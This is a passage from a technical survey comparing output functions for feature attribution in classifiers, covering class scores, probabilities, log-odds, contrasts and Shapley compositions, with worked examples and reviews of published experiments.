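About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the results of the full set of trees, both for the film reviews and for the captioned pictures, so sparsity doesn't seem to be limited to one output. However, the two tasks also differ in their models and data, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of the output function, and neither paper describes a test that does. Kang and colleagues report that only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the coefficients in their explanations are non-zero, but that is mostly because a long text has so many subsets.

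Fourier sparsity may depend less on the choice of output than the number of salient dividends does. Both SPEX papers score an explanation by the share of the output's variance it reproduces across random masks. In the first ten-feature model, a sum of ten separate effects reproduces 96 percent of the variance in probability and 87 percent in log-probability, despite the hundreds of salient dividends. In the second model, such a sum reproduces 99 percent of the variance in log-odds. Random masks usually leave about half the features in place, where the curves are fairly straight. A dividend starts from the empty coalition and combines outputs with alternating signs, so it magnifies small departures from a straight line. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier terms for a similar reason, because computing them doesn't amplify noise in the output.

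ProxySPEX also relies on a second regularity: important interactions among many features usually come with important interactions among subsets of those features. In 20 examples from each of the same two tasks, when a set of features was among the most important, over 80 percent of the sets formed by leaving out one feature were too. Butler and colleagues treat this as a property of language models, but curvature in the output function would have a similar effect. Under the curvature rule, the interaction between two features is proportional to the product of their separate effects, so the strongest interactions tend to involve features that are strong on their own. Repeating the analysis on another scale would show how much of this pattern comes from the model and how much from the choice of output.

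## More than two classes: class scores, log-odds and contrasts

With three or more classes, a class's score and its log-odds against all the other classes give different attributions. Many papers on image networks explain the class score, which avoids the flattening of softmax but has a weakness that probability, log-odds and cross-entropy don't share.

### Adding the same amount to every class score

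If we add an amount $t$ to every class score, softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+t}} = \frac{e^t\,e^{z_c}}{e^t\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c,$$

so no probability changes. The amount can depend on the input, as long as it is the same for every class. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability for every input while their class scores respond to the input quite differently. Because Shapley values are linear, the attribution of each class score changes by the Shapley values of $t$. With a suitable $t$, one can turn the attribution of a class score into any other attribution.

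Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and trucks using two features, fur and slit pupils. All three scores are 0 when both features are removed. Fur adds 3 to the scores of "cat" and "dog", and slit pupils add 2 to "cat" alone. Adding both features raises the probability of "cat" from 0.333 to 0.876. A second model is identical except that it subtracts 4 from all three scores whenever fur is present. The table shows the Shapley values for "cat".

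| Output | Fur | Slit pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Class score, first model | 3 | 2 |
| Class score, second model | −1 | 2 |
| Probability, both models | 0.122 | 0.421 |
| Log-probability, both models | 0.244 | 0.722 |
| Log-odds against the rest, both models | 0.645 | 2 |
| Score of "cat" minus score of "dog", both models | 0 | 2 |
| Score of "cat" minus score of "truck", both models | 3 | 2 |

According to the class score, fur is the best evidence for a cat in the first model but evidence against a cat in the second, even though no user could tell the two models apart. Oh and Noh (2025) call this kind of reversal "sign collapse" in *Beyond Softmax*.

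Rearranging the softmax formula shows where the shift goes:

$$z_c = \ln p_c + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The last term is the same for every class and contains the whole shift. Of the 3 units that fur receives in the first model, only 0.244 come from making "cat" more probable, and the other 2.756 come from raising the class scores in general.

The problem also affects models that people choose for their transparency. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, studied classifiers that build each class score by adding up one curve per feature. They drew six toy models with a single feature and three classes. In one model all three curves rise, in another all three fall, and in another they oscillate. All six make identical predictions, in which class A becomes steadily more probable and classes B and C less probable. The chart of one model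 would lead an expert to think that B was becoming more probable too. Zhang and colleagues fix this by rewriting the curves after training to match the trends in the probabilities, without changing any prediction.

Heatmaps based on class scores usually look sensible, which is surprising if the scores are this arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that the scores may carry information about the images themselves. If all classes are equally common, $z_c$ can be read as the logarithm of $p(x \mid c)$ plus a constant. The score then measures how typical the image is of class $c$, and softmax is Bayes' rule. Ordinary training doesn't force the scores to have this meaning, but they may come close to it by accident. When Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks to fit the density of real images better,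 the gradients of the class scores became clearer and more informative. When they made the fit worse, the reverse happened. The better fit lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. If they are right, a clear class-score heatmap for "cat" may show what makes the picture a typical cat picture, but little about how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

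### An altered network with the same predictions

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a real network with a harmful shift. They modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its last pooling layer outputs feature maps, small grids that record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. Lerma and Lucas added up the values in the top left cell of every map, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every class score.

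They then compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method that computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each cell of each feature map, averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps. It usually then sets negative values in the sum to 0.

In a picture with a soccer ball, Grad-CAM highlighted the ball using the original network's class score, but the upper left corner using the altered network's class score. The same happened for the class "maze" in the same picture and for a picture of a dog. The heatmaps based on probability were identical for both networks.

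More training would not repair the altered network, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the shift is therefore 0. Trained from the same initial weights, the altered network would end up with the same weights as the original. Lerma and Lucas conclude that someone with access to a model repository could sabotage a model's explanations in a way that is hard to notice. They also think such a shift could arise by accident. Similarly, *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not constrain how the shared part of the scores relates to the image.

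In ordinary networks, though, the shift should be small. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class score is the class's probability minus its target (1 for the label and 0 for the rest), and these gradients add up to 0 over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change a feature's average weight over the classes in the last layer. Networks usually start with random weights centred on 0, so an average over 1,000 classes starts close to 0 and stays there.

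Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) offer some evidence for this in their reproduction study, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They made heatmaps for a network that recognizes 200 bird species and found that subtracting the average score of the other classes from the class score barely changed them. They attribute this to the tiny weight of each other class in the average. But a shift shared by all the classes would appear in that average at full strength, however many classes there are, so the shared part of this network's scores must have been small. This result comes from one network and may not hold for one that somebody has tampered with.

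Oh and Noh remove the shift by training a second set of scores. They keep the original network, copy its final layers, and train the copy to give a separate yes-or-no output for each class through a sigmoid. A shift in these scores would change those outputs, so training controls it. The original layers still make the prediction, and the heatmap comes from the copy. The weakness is that the heatmap describes scores that played no part in the prediction.

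### Outputs that the shift cannot change

Any output that can be calculated from the probabilities is safe from the shift. Four of them are in common use:

| Output | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $p_c$ | How much does each feature change the chance of this class? |
| Log-probability | $\ln p_c$ | How much does each feature reduce the loss if this class is the label? |
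| One-against-rest log-odds | $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ | How strongly does each feature support this class against all the others together? |
| Score difference | $z_c - z_d = \ln\frac{p_c}{p_d}$ | Why this class rather than that one? |

The score difference is the easiest to compute, because we just subtract one class-score attribution from another, and the shift cancels. It is also the most specific. In the example, fur correctly receives 0 when the rival is "dog" and 3 when it is "truck". But we have to choose the rival, and the attribution covers only that comparison. If a feature adds 1 to the score of "cat", 5 to the score of "truck" and nothing to the score of "dog", it counts in favour of "cat" against "dog" while making "cat" less probable.

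One-against-rest log-odds don't require choosing a rival class, but with three or more classes they lose the additivity that made log-odds attractive. In the example, fur adds 0.645 to the log-odds of "dog" if slit pupils are absent, but only 0.120 if they are present. Without slit pupils, "not a dog" means a cat or a truck, and fur rules out the truck. With slit pupils, it means mostly a cat, and fur doesn't help distinguish a dog from a cat. The two features therefore have an interaction of −0.52 in the log-odds of "dog", although their effects add up in every class score.

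When features are independent within each class, their evidence therefore adds up in the difference between two class scores, but not in the log-odds of one class against the rest. Ren and colleagues counted interactions using the log-odds of the true class. With more than two classes, counts like these can include interactions between features that are independent within each class.

### One gradient on three scales

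Grad-CAM and many other methods for images use gradients instead of coalitions, because one gradient costs about as much as a few runs of the network. Let $\ell$ be the one-against-rest log-odds of class $c$. Then $p_c = \sigma(\ell)$ for any number of classes, so the slopes from the two-class case still apply:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,\nabla \ell, \qquad \nabla \ln p_c = (1-p_c)\,\nabla \ell.$$

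To express $\nabla\ell$ in terms of the class scores, write $\ell = z_c - \ln\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}$ and differentiate:

$$\nabla \ell = \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ are the probabilities that the other classes would have if we ruled out class $c$, so they add up to 1. Wang and Wang, whose 2022 work Eriksson and colleagues reproduced, proposed this same difference as an explanation in its own right and called it the weighted contrast. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) had already given an equivalent formula for the gradient of the probability, $p_c\,(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k\nabla z_k)$.

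At a single input, $p_c$ is one number, so the gradients of the probability, log-probability and log-odds point in the same direction and differ only by a constant positive factor. Grad-CAM averages, weights, adds and drops negative values, and these steps only carry the factor through to the final map. Heatmap software normally stretches each map to fill the colour range, which removes the factor. The three outputs therefore produce the same Grad-CAM picture, apart from rounding. The class score produces a different one because its gradient lacks the subtracted terms.

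These identities explain a result that Lerma and Lucas (2023) reported without deriving it in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* When they used the log-probability instead of the probability, they saw no noticeable difference, with few exceptions. In their example, the two maps are nearly the same for Grad-CAM and for a variant that keeps only positive gradients, but they differ for RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients at a series of inputs between a baseline and the image.

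The probability changes along such a path, so each point has its own factor. Suppose the probability is 0.01 at an early point and 0.5 at a later one. Suppose also that an animal's ears affect the log-odds only at the early point, and that its pupils affect the log-odds just as strongly but only at the later point.

| | Ears (probability 0.01) | Pupils (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 |
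| Probability | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability | 0.99 | 0.50 |

In log-odds, the ears and pupils are equally important. In probability, the pupils are 25 times as important as the ears, and in log-probability, the ears are twice as important as the pupils. Rescaling the colour range cannot turn one of these maps into another.

Shapley values also differ between outputs because probabilities vary across coalitions, just as they do between points on a path. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats each location in the feature maps as a player and replaces the output with its linear approximation at the full image. Each location then makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, equal to its feature values times the gradient at the full image. These contributions form the heatmap of HiResCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM. The approximation uses a single gradient,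 so it hides the differences between the three outputs. Cai also proposes ShapleyCAM, which adds a correction for curvature. The three outputs have different curvature, so their ShapleyCAM maps can differ again.

Lerma and Lucas recommend probability for path methods, which pass through points where its gradient is large. For Grad-CAM they accept class scores, because the gradient of the probability vanishes when the network is confident. They also give an argument for probability that doesn't depend on tampering. When the network predicts the correct class $c$, the gradient of the loss is $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, so the probability of that class is enough to determine how an input affects the loss. The class score alone is not enough, because the loss also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

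### A probability heatmap as a sum of contrasts

Cai proves a theorem that turns the gradient formula into a statement about pictures. Let $E_k$ be the Grad-CAM heatmap for the score of class $k$, before negative values become 0. The heatmap for the probability of class $c$ is then

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

One line of the published proof has the sign reversed, but the theorem is correct. The proof uses only the chain rule and the fact that Grad-CAM is linear in the gradient up to that point, so the theorem also applies to HiResCAM.

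In the heatmap for a class's probability, each rival class's heatmap is subtracted in proportion to the rival's probability. In a picture of a boxer dog next to a tiger cat, the class-score heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog. The probability heatmap for "tiger cat" doesn't, because "boxer" is a strong rival and subtracting its heatmap, which is bright on the dog, cancels that region.

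The same thing happens without gradients. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) weight each feature map by the network's response to the image masked with that map. Their heatmap for "cat" covered both animals in the image when they used class scores, but only the cat when they used probabilities. They chose probabilities because the overall level of the class scores varies unpredictably between masked images. That level is the shared term, which softmax removes. The method still works for improbable classes. In one picture, the network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6 percent and "tiger cat" 0.2 percent, and the heatmaps located both animals.

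Subtracting rival classes' scores can be a drawback. If the two most probable classes are both dog breeds, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the heatmap may show only an ear or a patch of colour. This helps explain why the network chose this breed, but the class score is better for finding the dog, provided nobody has tampered with that score.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the weighted contrast with the simpler mean contrast, which subtracts the average score of the other classes, and max contrast, which subtracts only the score of the highest-scoring other class. They used nine pretrained networks and changed images very slightly in the direction each explanation indicated. Changes based on the weighted and max contrasts raised the target class's probability and the networks' accuracy, whereas changes based on the plain class score and the mean contrast mainly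 raised the class score.

Their other test used bird pictures in which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. On average, the runner-up had 28.8 percent of the top two species' combined probability. When the team blurred everything except the areas that supported the runner-up according to its class-score heatmap, the runner-up's share rose to 46.1 percent. With the areas from the weighted heatmap, it rose to 75.9 percent. The weighted heatmap highlights whatever separates the two species, so it should do better on this kind of test, but not necessarily on a test of finding the whole bird.

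When only two classes are plausible, the max contrast for one is the exact negative of the max contrast for the other, and the weighted contrasts are nearly negatives of each other. When three classes are plausible, the weighted contrast includes all three.

### Near-certain predictions and ReST

In Cai's theorem, every term contains the probability of a rival class, so the whole heatmap fades as $p_c$ approaches 1. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classifies a picture as an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The heatmap for the class score shows the animal correctly, but the heatmap for the probability does not.

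To get the benefits of both, Cai proposes an output called ReST (residual softmax target-class), which adds the class score to the log-probability:

$$g_{\text{ReST}} = z_c + \ln p_c.$$

Its heatmap is

$$E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

For the axolotl, the sum vanishes but $E_c$ remains, so the heatmap still shows the animal. In the picture with the cat and the boxer, the sum is large enough to keep the heatmap for "tiger cat" off the dog. All of Cai's experiments use this output, except the ablation that tests ReST itself.

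ReST fails the shift test, because adding $t$ to every score leaves $\ln p_c$ unchanged but raises $z_c$ by $t$. In the example with cats, dogs and trucks, the ReST attributions in the first model are 3.24 for fur and 2.72 for slit pupils. In the second model, which makes the same predictions, they are −0.76 and 2.72. Before any stretching of colours, Lerma and Lucas's alteration would change a ReST heatmap by exactly as much as it would change a class-score heatmap. ReST is most vulnerable to such shifts in the case that motivated it, when $p_c$ approaches 1, because its log-probability part disappears and only the raw class score remains.

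The vanishing heatmap can be fixed without switching to a raw score. At a probability of $1-10^{-15}$, $\nabla p_c$ is tiny, but its direction is still informative. Once rounding turns the probability into exactly 1, however, the computed factor $1-p_c$ becomes 0, and the axolotl's own score drops out of the gradient. Computing the log-odds directly from the class scores, as $z_c - \ln\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}$, avoids that factor, and the result doesn't change when the same amount is added to every class score.

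The log-odds also have a drawback for such predictions, because the weights $\alpha_k$ still add up to 1 even when the rivals' total probability is below $10^{-15}$. The heatmap may then show how an axolotl differs from whichever other species happens to be least improbable, which few users would have asked about. Subtracting the average of all the class scores from $z_c$, in ReST or on its own, would avoid both the shift and the arbitrary rival. Judging by the bird heatmaps, the result in an ordinary network would probably look much like the class-score heatmap.

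### Shapley compositions

All the outputs so far reduce the classifier's probabilities to one number before attribution begins. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) attributes the whole set of probabilities at once. Each feature receives one positive number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. Together they describe how the feature moves the prediction.

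Their method comes from the statistics of compositions, such as the percentages of minerals in a rock, where only the ratios between the parts matter. In the geometry John Aitchison defined for compositions, one "adds" two of them by multiplying them part by part and rescaling the result to a total of 1. Bayes' rule combines a prior with a likelihood in the same way. The composition with equal parts plays the role of 0. To average compositions, one averages the logarithms of the ratios between their parts and converts back.

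The Shapley formula still applies when these operations replace ordinary addition and averaging. A feature's Shapley composition is its average contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. Noé and colleagues prove that it is the only attribution that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this geometry. Efficiency here means that combining the starting probabilities with the compositions of all the features gives the prediction.

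In the example with three classes, the compositions are:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fur | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Slit pupils | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Prediction | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |

Multiplying the first three rows column by column and rescaling gives the last row. The row for fur shows that fur rules out "truck" but doesn't help choose between "cat" and "dog".

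To draw the compositions as arrows, we need coordinates in which Aitchison's addition becomes ordinary addition. For three classes, Noé and colleagues use

$$u_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}, \qquad u_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{p_3}.$$

With "cat", "dog" and "truck" as classes 1, 2 and 3, the coordinate $u_1$ compares "cat" with "dog", and $u_2$ compares those two with "truck".

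| | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Length of arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0 | 2.449 | 2.449 |
| Slit pupils | 1.414 | 0.816 | 1.633 |
| Prediction | 1.414 | 3.266 | 3.559 |

The arrows for the two features, placed end to end, lead from the starting probabilities to the prediction. An arrow's length measures how much the feature changes the probabilities overall, and its direction shows which classes become more probable.

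For a network with softmax, the coordinates are weighted sums of the class scores, and adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged. By linearity, if we average class scores over the stand-ins for removed features, we can compute a feature's Shapley composition by applying softmax to its Shapley values for all the class scores. Fur has the values 3, 3 and 0 in the first model and −1, −1 and −4 in the second, and softmax turns both lists into 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. So class-score attributions become meaningful once we have them for every class and look only at the differences between them. The logarithm of the ratio of two parts of a Shapley composition is the attribution of the difference between those two classes' scores, so the composition contains every pairwise contrast.

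This geometry also preserves the additive form of Bayes' rule for more than two hypotheses. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes among those who held that weight of evidence doesn't extend beyond two. They agree that it doesn't if each log-ratio is treated separately, but if the log-ratios are treated together as a vector, the posterior is again the prior plus the evidence.

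Noé and colleagues illustrate their method with a classifier for three species of iris. For one versicolor flower, the arrows have lengths of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The two petal arrows point in almost the same direction. Petal length has hardly any effect in the direction of virginica (0.01), so it mainly separates versicolor from setosa.

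They criticize the usual practice of explaining the log-odds of each class separately, because the explanations are inconsistent with each other. In the cats and dogs example, if we start from equal probabilities and add fur's attribution to the log-odds of each class, the resulting probabilities are 0.488, 0.423 and 0.024, which add up to 0.935. The total returns to 1 only after we also add the attributions of slit pupils. The inconsistency matters for a chart that follows all the classes from start to finish, but not for a reader interested in one class.

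The method's estimation algorithm assumes that the features are independent, and the experiments are small demonstrations. The arrows need one dimension fewer than there are classes, so a single drawing can show at most four classes. For ten handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues draw two coordinates at a time, one comparing 0 with 6 and the other comparing 1 with the pair 7 and 8. Bar charts can show all ten classes, but not the geometry.

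The length of an arrow can also mislead, because it weights every pair of classes equally, even improbable ones. Fur has a longer arrow than slit pupils because it rules out trucks, even if cat and dog are the only plausible classes. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, and only 999 of them include the predicted class. A feature could therefore have the longest arrow mainly because it changes the relative scores of classes to which the network already gives low probability.

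## Experiments that compare the outputs

To find out how much the output function matters in practice, researchers have to change only the output and keep the model, the removal technique and the index the same. Few experiments do this. Several come close but also change something else, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Naive Bayes on ten datasets

On ten public two-class datasets, Lemaire and colleagues compared their exact log-odds formula for naive Bayes with KernelSHAP, which they ran on the same classifier's probabilities. For each method, they averaged each feature's absolute Shapley values over the cases to get a list of importances, then measured how well the two lists agreed.

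| Dataset | Features used | Background rows | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tictactoe | 5 | all 958 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KRFCC | 3 | all 858 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crx | 7 | all 690 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 9 | all 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ionosphere | 9 | all 351 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Breast | 8 | all 699 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 13 | 1,000 of 48,842 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Spam | 29 | 200 of 4,307 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
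| Telco | 10 | 1,000 of 7,043 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Twonorm | 20 | 200 of 7,400 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The Pearson correlation is 1 if one set of importances is an increasing linear function of the other. The Kendall correlation compares only their order. One of the 21 pairs of features changes order on Crx, and 28 of the 190 pairs do on Twonorm.

Lemaire and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree well. The four datasets with the lowest Kendall correlations are the four on which KernelSHAP could not use every row within its limit of two hours per dataset, so it explained 1,000 randomly chosen cases against a sample of the background. These datasets also have the most features, and features of nearly equal importance easily swap ranks, which is how Lemaire and colleagues explain the result on Twonorm. The disagreement could therefore come from sampling, near-ties or the output function.

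The other six datasets give a cleaner comparison, and in them the choice between probability and log-odds barely changes the overall importances. But these importances are averages of absolute values, so they omit signs, and two features can swap ranks for many applicants without swapping ranks in the average. In Kumar and Chandran's simulations, some individual attributions disagreed in sign and some in feature ranking.

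A second experiment in the same paper does look at individual cases, and it tests whether it matters if averaging comes before or after the conversion to log-odds. It compares each feature's Shapley value, which uses average log-odds, with its weight of evidence, which uses the log-odds of average probabilities. The Kendall correlation between the two within a case, averaged over the cases, ranged from 0.82 on Ionosphere to 1.00 on Tictactoe. At 0.82, the two measures rank about 9 percent of feature pairs in opposite order.

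Lemaire and colleagues offer two explanations for this agreement. Their classifier's feature weights multiply both measures and may largely determine both rankings. Alternatively, the average weight of evidence, which is the only difference between the measures, may be small or similar for all features. They leave determining which explanation is correct to future work. If the weights are responsible, an ordinary naive Bayes classifier, which has no such weights, could show less agreement.

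### Three outputs for Grad-CAM

Cai compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the class score, the probability and ReST, which is the class score plus the log-probability. Each heatmap was for the class that ResNet-18 predicted for an image from the ImageNet validation set. Most of the measures use a masked image, which Cai makes by multiplying the image by its heatmap so that only the highlighted areas stay bright.

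| Measure | Better if | Class score | Probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability, highlighted areas kept | lower | 30.20 | 32.55 | 18.71 |
| Share of images whose probability rises, highlighted areas kept | higher | 23.72 | 21.41 | 33.92 |
| Average drop in probability, highlighted areas removed | higher | 42.20 | 38.89 | 51.90 |
| Similarity to the masked image's own heatmap | higher | 95.93 | 96.23 | 97.65 |
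| Total brightness of the heatmap | lower | 27.58 | 28.87 | 38.68 |
| Combined score | higher | 77.80 | 76.38 | 77.22 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the similarity, 100 minus the brightness, and 100 minus the drop in the first row.

The first three measures use probability, yet the probability heatmaps ranked last on all three. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the original image, while the measures depend on the output for a heavily altered version of it. The probability column also covers log-probability and log-odds, which give nearly the same Grad-CAM heatmaps.

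ReST has a clear lead on the first three measures, but its heatmaps are 40 percent brighter than those for the class score. A brighter heatmap leaves more of the image visible when the test keeps the highlighted areas, and removes more of the image when the test removes them. Either effect can improve the results even if the heatmap is no better at finding the right areas. Cai acknowledges the problem and cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives almost every pixel the same weight and gets nearly perfect scores on three of the measures. The class score is ahead by 0.58 points on the combined score, which penalizes brightness. Scaling all the heatmaps to the same total brightness before the test would show how much of ReST's lead remains.

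The published numbers also need checking, because the ReST results that the paper labels as Grad-CAM match its ShapleyCAM results on the same network to the last digit. The Grad-CAM results with ReST, which appear elsewhere in the paper, differ by less than 0.2 points on every measure, so the ranking does not change. The size of ReST's lead is harder to explain. When the network is nearly certain, the ReST heatmap is almost identical to the class-score heatmap, so the whole improvement has to come from images on which the network was less sure. Splitting the results by the network's confidence would test this.

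A measure that uses probability still requires a choice of scale. The average drop divides the fall in probability by the starting probability, so a fall from 0.999 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both count as about 50 percent. The two falls are also about equal in log-probability. But the first is about 50 times as large as the second in plain probability, and about 10 times as large in log-odds.

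### How well a sum of separate effects fits

An attribution gives each feature one number, and these numbers describe a model best when the features' effects add up. We can therefore compare outputs by removing many random sets of features and checking how closely the sum of the features' separate effects predicts each output.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) uses such a fit to find the passages on which a language model based its answer. It removes random sets of sentences from the text supplied with the question, computes the probability that the model gives its original answer, and fits a linear model to the log-odds of that probability. Each sentence's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution.

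For long answers, these log-odds are nearly equal to the log-probability. If an answer has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.000014. Its log-odds and log-probability are both about −11.16 and differ only in the fifth decimal place. SPEX explains log-probability for generated text, apart from dividing by the number of tokens. The choice between log-odds and log-probability matters mainly for short answers, such as "yes" or "no".

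Log-odds suit a linear fit because log-odds, like sums, are unbounded. The three-feature model from the discussion of saturation shows how a linear fit to probability can go wrong. The table gives least-squares fits to all eight coalitions of its features.

| | Fit to log-odds | Fit to probability |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $A$ | 2.25 | 0.129 |
| Effect of $B$ | 1.75 | 0.236 |
| Effect of $C$ | 4.25 | 0.370 |
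| Prediction with all three features | 6.75 | 1.147 |
| True output with all three features | 7 | 0.999 |
| Variance explained in log-odds | 94% | undefined |
| Variance explained in probability | 85% | 84% |

The fit to probability predicts a 115 percent chance when all three features are present, and a probability above 100 percent has no log-odds. The fit to log-odds does slightly better even when we compare the two fits in probability, using the sigmoid to convert its predictions.

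However, the better fit, to log-odds, ranks $A$ above $B$, and the fit to probability reverses that order. The Shapley values give the same ranking as the linear fit on each scale. A lender who wants to know which feature adds more to the probability of default needs the probability ranking, even though the linear fit to log-odds is good enough that one number per feature leaves little out.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give a different reason for using log-odds. Their method attributes a prediction to training examples instead of features, and it approximates the output as a linear function of the network's weights. If $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss equals $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ for any number of classes, which is the loss of a logistic regression. They can therefore treat a network with 1,000 classes as a single logistic regression and use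 an existing formula for the effect of leaving out one training example. To test the attributions, they retrained networks on 100 random halves of the training data, five times each, and checked whether the summed scores of the included examples ranked the resulting outputs correctly. For the language model BERT, the attributions predicted the outputs better after they removed a final layer that made the outputs saturate. This fits the idea that saturation makes linear predictions less accurate, but it doesn't test the choice of output function directly, because they changed the model instead.

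*TRAK* doesn't compare its choice with other outputs in those tests, but *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) makes that comparison for a related method, TrackStar. On one measure, the loss scored 0.295, the log-odds 0.293 and the class score 0.288. On a second, the scores were 0.406, 0.403 and 0.388, in the same order. On a third, the loss and the log-odds tied at 0.87 percent, and the class score was 0.71 percent. The paper reports that the choice has "fairly little effect" and uses the loss in the final version of the method.

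Loss and log-odds nearly tied, as expected, because their gradients for a single token lie along the same line, as they do for heatmaps. When we add up several tokens, the two totals can differ in direction, because the ratio between the two gradients depends on each token's probability. The gradient of the class score has a different direction even for one token, and the class score came last on all three measures, though never by much.

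### Metrics for activation patching

Researchers who use activation patching to study the inside of language models face the same choice of output. They run a model on a normal prompt and on an altered one, for example with a name changed. They then copy one component's activations from the normal run into the altered run and measure how far the output moves back toward the original answer.

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared three measures of the effect of patching in GPT-2 models. These were the probability of the correct answer, the logit difference (the class score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the normal and patched runs. They generally favoured the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

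This happens because probability saturates near 0. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 in the normal run and 0.01 in the altered run, and only one wrong answer is plausible, so the logit difference equals the log-odds. The runs then differ by 6.79 in log-odds. Restoring a harmful component lowers the log-odds by 1, which is 15 percent of the gap. The probability falls from 0.01 to 0.004, a change of only 0.7 percent of the gap in probability, which would be invisible on most charts. Restoring a helpful component of the same strength closes 15 percent of the gap in log-odds but only 2 percent in probability.

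The other two measures also have limitations. If a component makes both candidate names more likely than every other word, the probability of the correct name rises but the logit difference stays the same. The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes every word into account but is never negative, so it grows whether a patch makes the correct answer too likely or too unlikely.

More recent comparisons of outputs are scarce, apart from Delaunay's mixed results for Shapley values.

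### How a test can favour its own scale

None of these experiments settles which output to explain, because each test also needs an output function for its own measurements. The choice of function can change how features are ranked. In the three-feature model, Shapley values rank the features $C$, $A$, $B$ in log-odds and $C$, $B$, $A$ in probability.

A common test, deletion, removes features from the full input in order of rank, and a good ranking makes the output fall quickly. Another test, insertion, adds them to the empty coalition in the same order, and a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. We can combine the two by adding up the outputs at the intermediate steps of insertion and subtracting those of deletion.

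For the log-odds ranking, insertion passes through $\{C\}$ and $\{A,C\}$, which have log-odds of 2 and 6. Deletion passes through $\{A,B\}$ and $\{B\}$, which have log-odds of 2 and 1. The score is $2+6-2-1=5$. The table gives the scores of both rankings on three scales, where log-probability uses the positive class as the label.

| Scale of the test | Log-odds ranking ($C$, $A$, $B$) | Probability ranking ($C$, $B$, $A$) |
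|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 5 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.266 | 0.482 |
| Log-probability | 0.311 | 0.675 |

Each ranking wins when the test uses its own scale. With three features, this has to happen. If we collect the terms, the score is twice the difference between the Shapley values of the first and last features, computed on the scale of the test:

$$v(\{r_1\}) + v(\{r_1,r_2\}) - v(\{r_2,r_3\}) - v(\{r_3\}) = 2\,(\phi_{r_1} - \phi_{r_3}),$$

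where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the features in order of rank. The highest possible score therefore goes to any ranking that puts the largest Shapley value on that scale first and the smallest last. A researcher who ran only the first row of the table would report that log-odds attributions are more faithful to the model, and one who ran only the second would report the opposite.

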